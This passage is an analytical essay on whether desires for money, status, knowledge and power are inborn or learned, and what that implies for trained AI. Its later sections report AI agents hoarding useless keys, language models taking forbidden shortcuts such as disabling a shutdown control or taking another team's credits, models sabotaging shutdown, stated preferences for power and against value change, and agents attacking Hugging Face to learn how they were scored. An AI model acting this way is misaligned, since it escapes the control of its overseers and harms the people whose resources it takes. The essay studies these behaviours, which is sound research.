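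Foragers are the most informative group, because humans lived by foraging for most of their history. The correlation between status and leaving descendants was 0.18 among foragers, even though many foraging societies are fairly equal and status might have made almost no difference there. It was also 0.18 among farmers, 0.17 among people who grow food in small gardens, and 0.29 among herders, though the herder figure is based on only 15 results. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* likewise found, across 90 human populations, that inequality in reproduction varied little with how people got their food.

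The payoff is much larger in other primates. The figure for male rank and mating success was 0.80, compared with about 0.20 for mating success in human societies where men can have several wives. (These figures use a stretched scale, on which 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The smaller figures hardly change.)

The human results cover only men, and they can't establish that status itself leads to more children. A strong, healthy man may hunt well and father many children even if nobody admires him. Of the measures of status researchers used, only political influence comes close to respect, though the correlation was much the same for every measure.

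These payoffs are difficult to use as evidence for a built-in desire for status. Samuelson and Swinkels' model suggests that selection is most likely to favor a built-in reward for something when people would otherwise underestimate its benefits. Where men could have several wives, status correlated at 0.25 with the number of children born and 0.20 with mating success, but only 0.08 with whether the children survived. A man can see that respected men attract more women, so if he wants sex, he already has a reason to seek status, even without a built-in desire for it.

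*The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, dominance and prestige are both associated with having more children within marriage, but only prestige is also associated with fewer of those children dying. People could not easily learn the link between prestige and child survival from their own families, so there is more reason to expect selection to have made respect rewarding than to have made winning fights rewarding.

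### Why twins can't settle it

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. *Heritability* is the proportion of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, a simple estimate is

heritability = 2 × (r₁ − r₂)

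Kovas, Garon-Carrier and colleagues (2015), in *Why children differ in motivation to learn*, asked nearly 13,000 twins in six countries how much they enjoyed their school subjects. The average correlation was 0.46 for identical twins and 0.16 for fraternal twins. The formula doubles the difference, which gives a heritability of 60 per cent. This can't be right, because heritability can't be higher than the correlation between identical twins brought up together. The formula gives too high an answer when genes work in combination, since fraternal twins rarely share a whole combination. A better estimate is about 46 per cent, with the shared home explaining almost none of the variation. But children's enjoyment of a subject correlated closely with how good they thought they were at it, so it is a rough measure of curiosity.

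Estimates of how heritable the desire for power is vary widely. *Phenotypic, Genetic and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* (Schermer, Feather and colleagues, 2008) studied 690 Australian twins and estimated that valuing power was 10.8 per cent heritable, with a plausible range of 0 to 39 per cent. The questionnaire's "power" also includes prestige and wealth. *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (Knafo and Spinath) used the same kind of questionnaire with German children and estimated 49 per cent heritability for a broader scale, which sets power and achievement against concern for others.

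Researchers have also studied "social dominance orientation", a preference for some groups to rank above others. Earlier studies put its heritability at about 30 per cent, according to *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025). A person could agree with one statement in that paper's questionnaire, "If some groups kept to themselves, we would have fewer problems", without wanting to be in charge of anyone.

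*Material values are largely in the family* (Giddens, Schermer and Vernon, 2009) found no genetic influence on the overall materialism scores of 240 pairs of twins. Genes seemed to influence only one of the three parts of materialism, the belief that owning more would make a person happier.

Heritability measures why people *differ* in a desire, so these figures don't show that curiosity is inborn or that materialism is learned, though both may be true. Suppose everyone is born with a desire for respect with a strength of 10, and upbringing adds between 0 and 4. All the differences come from upbringing, so the heritability is zero, although most of the desire is inborn.

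A desire can be heritable and still be learned. *Quantifying the heritability of belief formation* notes that taking part in the stock market is heritable, but nobody is born wanting to own shares. Genes may affect how well people handle numbers or how much risk they tolerate, and those traits affect what people learn to do. Similarly, a child who inherits a good memory may win praise at school and learn to enjoy lessons.

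### Where people own little or may not boast

An inherited desire for wealth is less likely than an inherited desire for respect. According to *Polygyny without wealth*, humans lived by hunting and gathering for more than 90 per cent of the species' history, moving often and accumulating no material wealth. People who regularly move camp have to carry whatever they own, so natural selection is unlikely to have favoured a love of large stores. Such a desire could have evolved to some extent since farming began about 12,000 years ago, as the ability to digest milk as an adult spread among herding peoples in less time than that.

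An experiment with the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, suggests that attachment to possessions depends on experience. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) gave each person one of two similar items and offered to swap it for the other. Hadza who lived far from markets swapped about half the time, as expected if they felt no special attachment to what they had. Those with more contact with markets usually kept theirs. The experiment didn't test whether people wanted more possessions, though, and people who move near markets may differ from those who don't.

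Respect matters even where nobody can get rich. Among the BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, men who were popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives. Other groups try to stop people from showing off. In *Status drives men's reproductive success across non-industrial world* (2016), Adrian Jaeggi gives the example of the !Kung of the Kalahari, whose customs forbid hunters from bragging about their success. The anthropologist Richard Lee reported that the !Kung also belittled a good hunter's kill so that he wouldn't start to think of himself as a chief.

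People don't usually make rules against things nobody wants to do, so these customs suggest that some hunters would boast if they could. If people wanted status only because their culture praised it, we might expect the desire to be weak where the culture mocks it. But a !Kung hunter can still learn that status is useful, because good hunters among foragers attract more allies and more fertile wives, as von Rueden and Jaeggi describe. The ideal test would be a society where respect brings no benefits, but there may never have been one.

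Levelling customs are also evidence about the desire for power. In many nomadic foraging groups the adults, or at least the men, decide matters by consensus and join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them. Those who dislike a would-be boss can also leave. This suggests that some people everywhere try to control others, and that most people resent it. We can't tell from the customs alone how many would try if nobody stopped them.

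The evidence on curiosity comes from a narrower range of societies. The six countries in the twin study all had compulsory schooling, and the experiments on paying for useless information have mostly involved people in industrial countries.

### A verdict on each desire

The table brings this evidence together with the earlier experiments on whether each desire lasts once its object stops being useful.

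| | Money | Status | Knowledge | Power over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of onset | After infancy | Infants notice rank by ten months, but may not want it | Newborns attend to novelty | Babies enjoy moving objects, but may not want to control people |
| Other species | Monkeys want tokens only after training | Rank is common, but mostly through dominance | Monkeys, mice and birds pay for early news | Dominance is common, but brings food and mates |
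| Twins | Little genetic influence on materialism | No separate measure | Enjoyment of school about 46% heritable | From 11% to 49%, on scales that mix in other values |
| Cultures | Attachment to goods varies with contact with markets | Respect brings benefits everywhere, even where boasting is forbidden | Little comparison | Some people seek it, and many groups resist them |
| After the use ends | Tokens lose their appeal, though the rich keep saving | Tested only in short games | Animals keep exploring without food | Tested only within one session |
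| Verdict | Learned, but draws on inherited rewards | Probably has an inherited core | Has an inherited core | Unsettled |

The desire for knowledge has the strongest case for an inherited core, because the evidence comes from newborns, other species and animals that keep exploring without reward. Any one of these findings could have another explanation, but an explanation based only on learning would have to account for all of them. The core may be quite simple, such as a liking for novelty or for events that are neither too predictable nor too random. An adult's desire to understand tax law or the Byzantine Empire must depend a great deal on learning.

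The evidence that the desire for status has an inherited core is weaker, since learning could explain most of it. The best argument for inheritance is that respect seems to have helped people leave descendants throughout human history, partly in ways they couldn't easily notice. The inherited core could be a simple liking for attentive faces, and children could then learn what earns respect where they live, such as hunting well or owning a large car.

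Calling money "learned, but draws on inherited rewards" could be an empty claim unless it predicts when the desire will weaken, because any learned desire must start from something that was already rewarding. If the appeal of wealth comes partly from respect, people should care less about growing rich where wealth brings no admiration. If it comes from an instinct to hoard, admiration should make little difference. The rich people who compared fortunes or wanted control seem to fit the first prediction better, while the retired bookkeeper, who neither hides her savings nor shows them to anyone, might fit the second. However, our closest relatives don't generally store food, so a hoarding instinct would have to be fairly new or left over from a very distant ancestor.

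Power is the least settled of the four because evidence of a built-in desire to control events doesn't show that the desire to control people is also built in. A baby who makes her father laugh may enjoy it for the same reason that she enjoys moving a mobile. She could grow up wanting power over people because they are the most responsive things around her, without any separate instinct to dominate. This wouldn't easily explain why students paid to set a stranger's earnings but hardly ever paid to set a charity's. Our primate relatives' contests over rank make an inherited taste for dominance plausible, but those contests also bring food and mates, so the animals may not want rank for its own sake.

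Researchers could help test whether an interest in controlling people is inborn by giving toddlers two buttons, one that makes a puppet dance and one that makes an adult stranger dance. An inborn interest would seem more likely if toddlers preferred to control the adult even when the puppet was just as lively, but didn't prefer the adult when they could only watch.

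## What the two accounts predict about trained AI

Money, information and control would help an AI system with most jobs anyone might give it. A system trying to cure a disease could spend money on experiments, and one running an election campaign could spend it on advertising. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that a few means, such as resources and control, are useful for almost any final goal.

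In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known statement of this claim, and added that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this doesn't follow, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

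Bostrom and Thorstad both discuss power and money as means. The claim that an AI system might want them for their own sake is separate. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) distinguishes the two possibilities and notes that most of the debate has been about power and money as means.

A system that seeks power as a means needs goals large enough for power to help with, and it has to plan far enough ahead to see that power would help. A system that only wants to answer today's questions correctly, for example, has little use for wealth. A system that wants power for its own sake could take whatever control is within reach without any larger plan, and it would keep doing so after the control had stopped being useful.

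### How much human ambition proves

Instrumental convergence seems obvious to many people because they have acted on it themselves. They earn and save money before they know what they will spend it on, and can imagine a cleverer person doing it better. Ngo warns against relying on this intuition. Evolution may have given people a drive for power, so it is hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from working out that power is useful. Humans came to dominate the planet through many individuals each making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further, without anybody planning centuries ahead.

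The experiments on power support this warning, since some students paid to set a stranger's earnings when they had nothing else to gain by it. If much human ambition comes from wanting power for its own sake, we can infer little from it about a machine that can reason but lacks that desire.

If people seek power because selection gave them a taste for it, human ambition is weak evidence that reasoning leads to power-seeking. But it isn't evidence that AI systems will be unambitious, since training might give them a similar taste. Samuelson and Swinkels' model offers some reassurance, because it implies that a means needs its own reward mainly when a creature misjudges how useful it is. An AI system that has read thousands of books on economics already knows what money is for. Even so, it might come to want money for its own sake, because simply pursuing money could save the effort of working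 out each time whether it would help.

### Evolution, a lifetime or a library

Suppose a developer trains an AI system on thousands of simulated businesses, and in nearly all of them it does better if it builds a cash reserve. The developer then puts it in charge of a real café that will close for good on Friday. Any money left over will be worthless by Saturday, and the owner wants to spend it all on a staff party. The system knows all this. Whether it still holds some money back may depend on what its training most resembles.

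If training resembles evolution, it keeps changes to the network that raise its score in each simulated business, much as natural selection keeps genes that increase reproductive success. But the network needn't want a high score, just as people don't mainly want descendants. It could instead want cash reserves for their own sake, because holding them raised the score during training. It might then hold money back on Friday even though it knows this is pointless, just as people paid for news they knew they couldn't use.

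If training resembles a lifetime of learning, the designers' reward function takes the place of hunger, thirst and other inborn drives. If that function rewarded only profit, cash reserves would gain learned value by leading to profit, as the chimpanzees' poker chips did by leading to grapes. The reserves would lose that value once they stopped leading to profit.

That prediction assumes that the system is still learning. Developers usually stop adjusting a language model's network before people use it, and Heylighen (2026) notes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that such a model doesn't learn from the prompts it receives. A learned value that is out of date when training ends will therefore stay out of date. The system could still spend the money if it acts on what it knows about Friday. Otherwise it will hold some back, just as it would if the taste were built in.

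More training could show which of the two comparisons fits better. Plain learning predicts that the appeal of reserves would fade if the developer trained the system on many more cafés that were about to close. But a built-in taste might disappear too, because selection removes tastes that do too much harm. A harmless taste would make a better test, because a learned one would fade once reward stopped following it, while selection would not act against a built-in one.

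The third comparison is between a trained AI and a reader. Before any other training, language models learn to predict a huge amount of human writing, and people often write about wanting money, admiration and power. Heylighen argues that the models absorb human values along with knowledge. If so, the café system may hold money back because a prudent owner in a book would, or throw the party because a generous one would. It may also copy desires that its training never rewarded, such as a wish for applause.

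| If training resembles | In place of inborn drives | A useful means | When the means stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Tastes that training builds into the network | May become one of those tastes | The taste stays, at least until it costs too much |
| A lifetime | The designers' reward function | Gains only learned value | Its value fades, if the system is still learning |
| Reading | Desires that people express in writing | Is attractive if people write as if they want it | Depends on whom the model is imitating |

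Each comparison could be right about part of the process, because developers often train a model on text first and by reward afterwards. The lifetime comparison also does not have to mean plain learning, because association might turn a means into an end in a network, as Mill thought it did in people.

### Whether status-seeking needs its own instinct

The AI researchers Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell debated online how many human desires are inborn. Cannell thinks the brain's main learning system rewards curiosity and empowerment, or control over what happens next. On his view, a child discovers that a lot depends on other people and that they are hard to influence, so she puts much of her effort into learning how to influence them. Status is then little more than a measure of her influence, and she needs no separate instinct to want it.

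Byrnes thinks that status-seeking, pride, guilt and the desire for revenge all come at least partly from inborn social instincts. People sometimes take revenge even when it wrecks everything else they care about, which they presumably wouldn't do if they had only learned that revenge is useful. He also points out that other animals compete for status, including a bird called the Arabian babbler. Cannell derives the desire for status from the desire for control, but Byrnes thinks the desire for control more often comes from the desire for status.

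Cannell argues that rewards are too rare in the real world for a system to learn from them alone, so any powerful learner will need something like curiosity or a drive for empowerment. He therefore expects capable AI systems to resemble ambitious people, and considers this dangerous unless designers also give them something like empathy. Byrnes agrees that a system will probably need curiosity, at least early in training, but he doesn't expect it to have human social instincts unless designers learn how those instincts work and deliberately add them. Some very capable people seem to lack several of these instincts, so intelligence evidently doesn't require the full set. Designers might also give a system drives that no person has ever had.

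Byrnes gives the example of a developer, Alice, who rewards an AI system for curiosity and for increasing her bank balance. Cannell replied that once the system was capable enough, its best plan would be to take control of the account, and Byrnes agreed that this would be a disaster. Both therefore expect such a system to seek power, but they disagree about whether it would start out with a drive for control or would mostly want control as a means to a larger balance.

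Students were willing to pay more to set a stranger's earnings than a charity's. This gives Byrnes some support, because a desire for influence alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Language models also count somewhat against Cannell's claim about what a capable learner needs, since they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text and nobody had to reward them for gaining control. But they could still have picked up a desire for status from that text.

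### When a shortcut becomes a goal

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, tried to quantify the possible goals of a future AI system. The forecast is background to a fictional scenario in which an AI company builds Agent-3, a system that can do the work of human research engineers. Kokotajlo sorts Agent-3's possible goals into several groups, including the goals in its written instructions, the goals its developers intended, and a desire for reward itself.

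Another group consists of things that went along with reward during training. Some are convergent means, such as knowledge, resources and power, that the system has come to want for their own sake. Others went along with reward only because of the particular training tasks. For example, a system that had played thousands of computer games might like making scores go up, and a counter on the screen might distract it from office work.

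Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that this group would be prominent among Agent-3's goals, and two colleagues gave 80 and 50 per cent. The percentages for the groups can add up to more than 100, because a system can have several kinds of goal at once. This group also includes the liking for scores and every other accidental goal, so none of these figures is the probability that an AI system will want power for its own sake. Kokotajlo describes the forecasters as extremely uncertain.

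In the story behind the forecast, developers first train a model to be a helpful assistant, then train it on long tasks. It learns that gathering information, building up resources and flattering people help it complete these tasks. At first it does these things because it reasons that they will make it more helpful. But this reasoning uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, until the system gathers resources without considering what they are for.

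Kokotajlo compares this kind of training with learning during a person's lifetime, and evolution with the company's choices about which designs to keep. In the story, though, means become ends, as Mill thought they could, rather than merely gaining learned value. The story also resembles the bookkeeper's saving, if she has kept using a shortcut that no longer works.

The means may become an end gradually. Halfway through training, the system might check on some tasks whether resources are useful, but skip the check on others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has argued that AI systems could seek power and disempower humanity, thinks the line between seeking power as a means and seeking it as an end is hazy. Kokotajlo describes one possible mixture, in which a system follows its official goals whenever they obviously apply and otherwise does whatever keeps its options open.

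One objection is that the goals the developers intended would also have earned high scores in training, so it isn't clear why the system would learn a substitute. Kokotajlo raises this too, and adds that convergent means are only a small part of the things that might correlate with reward. Thorstad argues that modern language models are less likely than simple systems to mistake a means for an end, because they can explain why it would be a mistake. When Thorstad suggested to GPT-4o that it could play a game by hoarding keys instead of opening the chests that earned points, it replied that this would be inefficient.

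That answer shows that the model understood the difference between the means and the end, but not that it cared only about the end. The bookkeeper could also explain that she will never need the money. Understanding the difference does make simple confusion a less likely cause, and it gives the model a way to correct itself if its other goals favour doing so.

### Acquired preferences

Heylighen denies that AI systems have inherent values. Living things must find food and avoid damage to survive, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do so. Competition for scarce resources also gave social animals a drive to dominate one another, which Heylighen thinks is why people compete for wealth, power and status. AI systems have no such history, and a language model simply stops if the electricity fails. Developers and customers select AI systems for being useful, which should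 make the systems eager to please rather than domineering. According to Heylighen, they have only "acquired preferences", which come from human text and feedback.

This is a good argument against assuming that AI systems share our evolved drives. But inherent values are roughly built-in desires and acquired preferences are roughly learned ones, and a learned desire can still be intrinsic. A system that had acquired a preference for resources could therefore want them for their own sake without ever having to struggle to survive. Selection for usefulness might even encourage this, because a system that is good at securing money and information will often be more useful.

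Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that no system could work out everything that would help it towards a goal. A chess game with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns allows around 30⁶⁰ sequences, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, and the real world is far more complicated. A system that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites and meteorites, and how its precautions against each affected the others. Language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that seem plausible in context, and human norms help to determine what seems plausible. Heylighen therefore thinks that a model planning a paperclip factory would never propose using people as raw material.

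But chess players can't calculate every sequence either, so they use rules of thumb about resources and control, such as taking the opponent's pieces and controlling the centre of the board. A player who could see to the end of every game wouldn't need to care how many pieces she had. Limited foresight may therefore make a general liking for resources more useful. Human norms might well rule out monstrous plans, but they wouldn't rule out milder forms of accumulation, such as asking for a bigger budget than the job requires, which people plausibly do.

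### When the reward contains the means

The lifetime comparison assumes that the designers' reward function contains only what they want for its own sake. But designers often have a program learn the reward function from people's choices, and people choose things partly for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If she dislikes them but an AI assistant assumes that she likes them, it will serve her more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

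The paper shows how badly this can go wrong in a model with three states. The labels and numbers here are a much simplified version of another of its examples, an AI therapist that treats people for obsessive-compulsive disorder:

- While the system waits for a patient, its true reward is 0. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one arrives, so the average wait is 100 steps.
- The patient does an exercise, resisting the urge to wash their hands for one minute. This is unpleasant, so the reward is −1. The system can repeat the exercise as often as it likes.
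- If the system moves on instead, the patient is cured, for a reward of 100, and the system goes back to waiting.

The best policy is to cure each patient promptly. Over many patients, this earns

(0.01 × −1 + 0.01 × 100) / 1.02

or 0.97 a step. The worst policy is to repeat the exercise for ever, which earns −1 a step.

Let r be the true reward of a state and V its long-run value, which counts everything that is likely to follow. The exercise has a very high V because a cure comes next. Marklund and colleagues suppose that the reward function the system actually uses is a blend:

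(1 − β)r + βV

The number β (beta) is the share of the blend that comes from long-run value. When β is 0, the system has the true reward function. The table shows the results for a β of only 0.03.

| | True reward | Long-run value, compared with waiting | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Cure | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| *Average per step if the system cures patients* | 0.97 | | 1.0 |
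| *Average per step if it repeats the exercise* | −1 | | 1.9 |

In the blended reward function, a cure still earns over 50 times as much reward as an exercise. But each cure means a long wait for the next patient, while the exercise gives a small reward at every step. The system therefore repeats the exercise forever, which is the worst thing it could do according to the true reward function. Formulas in a longer version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), imply that this happens once β exceeds about 0.02.

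The result depends on the long wait. If a cure gives a reward of 100 and waiting gives none, the system gets stuck once the exercise gives a reward of more than 0.99. If a new patient always arrived at the next step, the exercise would have to give more than 50 for the system to get stuck.

A common method of learning from human choices can produce a much larger β. It shows people pairs of short clips and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. If each clip shows a single step and people judge it by where it leads, the method learns long-run value instead of reward, so β is 1 and the exercise looks almost as good as the cure. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. A video-game system trained with a learned reward function behaved much like the imaginary therapist, staying at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key.

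A means that gets into the reward function this way should pass the removal test. If the exercises stopped leading to cures, ordinary learning would lower their learned value, but the reward function would still give a reward of 1.9 for each one, however long the system went on learning. The simulated animal's inborn reward for opening boxes worked similarly, except that this system's reward came from people's choices.

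The model is deliberately simple, and Marklund and colleagues accept that real reward functions are unlikely to be an exact blend of this kind. A company would notice a therapist that never cured anybody and correct the reward function, though the system might then get stuck on some other means. Researchers have also found ways to reward progress without changing which policy is best.

This route would favour the means that people approve of when they judge an AI system's work. Many judges would probably approve of a system that gathered more information before acting, so the reward function could easily come to reward gathering information. They would be more likely to mark a system down for taking control it didn't need, if they noticed.

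## How trained AI systems behave when the means stop being useful

Researchers have put simple AI systems in a position similar to the one in the imaginary example of the café that closes on Friday. Matthew Barnett suggested the set-up in 2019, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues built it as a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

A computer-controlled player, or agent, moved around a maze containing keys and chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest it opened used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

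The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures, at the top of the screen, of keys it already had.

This looks a lot like miserliness. The agent learned to play where keys were scarce, and it kept hoarding them where they were plentiful. Some of the usual explanations for miserliness, such as saving for a long old age or trying to impress relatives, don't apply to the agent, because the game ends and it has no relatives.

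But a miser knows what money is for, while the agent may only have learned to head for anything that looked like a key. It had no memory and chose each move from the current screen alone. It also chased pictures of keys, which suggests the same explanation, much as a gull chick will beg from a knitting needle. The agent never trained on the test mazes, so it had no chance to learn that spare keys were useless. The capuchins were learning throughout, and even they kept handing over worthless tokens for a while.

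Another game in the same paper suggests that habit may be part of the explanation. The agent had trained on levels where a coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end. One part of this type of agent chooses actions, and another estimates how much reward will follow. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it kept going right and passed through all 114 times, even though its own estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. The researchers didn't repeat this check with keys, so the key-collecting agent may have assigned keys a high value or may just have had a habit of fetching them.

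### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner.

Keys resemble money in that they help to get something else, but a corner of a maze is no use once the cheese has gone. Agents can learn to seek anything that went along with reward, so the keys experiment doesn't show that training favours seeking resources in particular. In a further test, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

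Trained agents might still commonly develop a taste for resources, because resources go along with reward in many kinds of training, while corners did so only in these mazes. But the experiments each used one kind of game, so they can't show whether an agent trained on many different tasks would come to like resources more than corners.

### How many spare keys it takes

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much experience of surplus keys an agent needs before it stops collecting too many. They rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. With standard training, the agent still collected too many keys unless at least about 10 per cent of its training mazes had a surplus. The cheese experiment gave a similar figure.

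A few mazes with spare keys may not be enough to correct the agent. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops when the agent's average is within 0.05 of the best possible. If 3 per cent of the mazes have spare keys, an agent that scored 0 in all of them would lose at most 0.03 from its average, so training could still stop.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to fix this by training the agent more often on mazes where it fell furthest short of the best possible score. This generally helped. The most flexible method worked no matter how rare the surplus mazes were, as long as there were some and the program was given the best possible score for each maze. When the program had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, the same method did worse than standard training in the keys game. Agents rarely get high scores in that game by luck, so the estimate could easily be too low.

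More varied training also helps in the coin game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

These agents had never read any human writing, so copying people can't explain their behaviour. Lifetime learning explains it well, since the taste for keys goes away once the agent has enough experience of keys that lead to nothing. The evolutionary comparison fits too, because hoarding lowered the agent's score and selection removes tastes that do that. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers could train a key-collecting agent further in mazes where the spare keys lie directly on its path, so that collecting them does no harm, and see whether the taste fades.

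### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a similar problem to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model read a maze as a grid of text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

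The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were mistakes, but three-quarters of those were towards the key. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with the roughly 50 per cent that might be expected if the key had no effect on its route.

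This is some evidence that the model is drawn to a useless means, but the instructions could explain it. They told the model what keys and doors do, and a person who had just read that might suspect that the key mattered. Someone who has played a lot of video games would probably pick it up too, so the imitation comparison fits at least as well as the others. Telling the model that the key does nothing would help rule out a misunderstanding. If the model then stopped going for the key, there would be little reason to say it had a desire for keys.

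### Shortcuts that no longer help

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a better removal test in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten language models office-like computer tasks, each with a proper procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. The model could ask for more money or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included using somebody else's account and disabling a control that was about to shut down a machine.

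The researchers ran every task under eight conditions. Their figures imply the following counts for six of them, each out of 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden but useful, and success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Useful, with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
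| Forbidden, with the proper procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The models almost never took the shortcut when it was useless, even though they were allowed to. If they had wanted extra credits or a longer-running machine for their own sake, they should have taken it anyway. They took the shortcut most often when they couldn't finish the task without it, which suggests that they mainly wanted to finish the task.

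The experiment could still have missed a weak taste for resources, because the shortcuts required some effort and there were too few cases to rule out a taste that shows up in one run in a hundred. Two Gemini models took about two-thirds of all the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

Role-play is a less likely explanation here than in many tests, because the models learned about the shortcut from files and tools rather than from a dramatic story. Models clearly mentioned the possibility of a test in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, though they could have suspected one without mentioning it. The results fit a system that acts on what it knows about its situation, even if earlier training gave resources a high learned value. They also fit imitation, since a sensible employee doesn't take another team's budget without a use for it, but they fit a strong built-in desire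 for resources much less well.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe experiments in which models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. But staying on helped them finish the problems. A follow-up analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda also suggested that unclear instructions explained much of the behaviour, and the results changed a lot with the wording of the prompt.

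*Justice After Identity* (2026) distinguishes a model that writes as though it wants to survive from one that stays on because this helps with its task. Neither necessarily has an intrinsic desire to stay on. Researchers could test for this desire by letting a model finish its work, making clear that no more is coming, and seeing whether it tries to keep the machine running.

### What models say they prefer

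Researchers can also ask models what they want. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From the models' choices, the researchers estimated how much utility each model gave each outcome.

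The researchers then scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models of all abilities tended to prefer outcomes that gave them more power without force. More capable models tended to dislike power that depended on force, with some exceptions. They were also less willing to have their values changed.

These results don't show that the models preferred power for its own sake, because none of the questions made power useless. In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models rated some situations by how likely they were to lead to a good result. A model could therefore rate power highly as a means to other outcomes on the list. It would be more informative to ask about power that has no lasting effect, such as control of a company for one day, after which a court reverses every decision.

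The preferences were fairly stable when the researchers changed the wording or order of the options, at least in larger models. But a model gives up nothing by choosing A or B, so the questions don't test whether it would make a sacrifice for what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) came closer to testing this by checking whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred.

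The models first chose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and government policies. Their choices were again consistent, and the utilities estimated from them predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. The models then competed at writing tasks, such as essays and translations. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. Other models judged the work without knowing what the writer had been promised.

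Wolfe's chimpanzees lifted heavy weights for poker chips, but the models didn't write better essays for the outcomes they had chosen. Work done for a preferred outcome beat work done for a less preferred one 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, because urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time, and even calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" had an effect.

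Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. The promise did have some effect, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, but developers had probably trained them to avoid such causes. A more important limitation is that Zhou and Ackerman didn't offer the models power or resources. A model might work harder for more computing time than for a policy it likes. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' stated preferences did predict their donation advice and their refusals.

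Imitation best explains the models' stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggest that this is because they learned from much the same text. GPT-4o also discounted delayed money roughly as people do, steeply at first and then more gradually. Human writing also includes many stories about machines that want power. Even Heylighen allows that a model might pick up the idea of turning people into paperclips from commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

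Researchers could test whether a model's preference for power comes from imitating human text. They would ask it the same questions when it has only learned to predict text and again after reward training. If it already prefers power at the earlier stage, reward training can't have created the preference. If the preference appears only later, imitation is a much weaker explanation.

### Information with no use

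Of these desires, curiosity has the strongest evidence of an inherited core in people, but researchers have tested it least in language models. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open up to four of seven information cards before choosing between two options. This measures what information a model seeks while it can still help with the decision. METR, an AI-testing group, investigated OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how they were scored, which is also useful information.

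A proper test would copy Bennett's experiment with lotteries and cards. After its last decision, a model could give up some of its winnings to learn the result a few steps sooner. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with language models.

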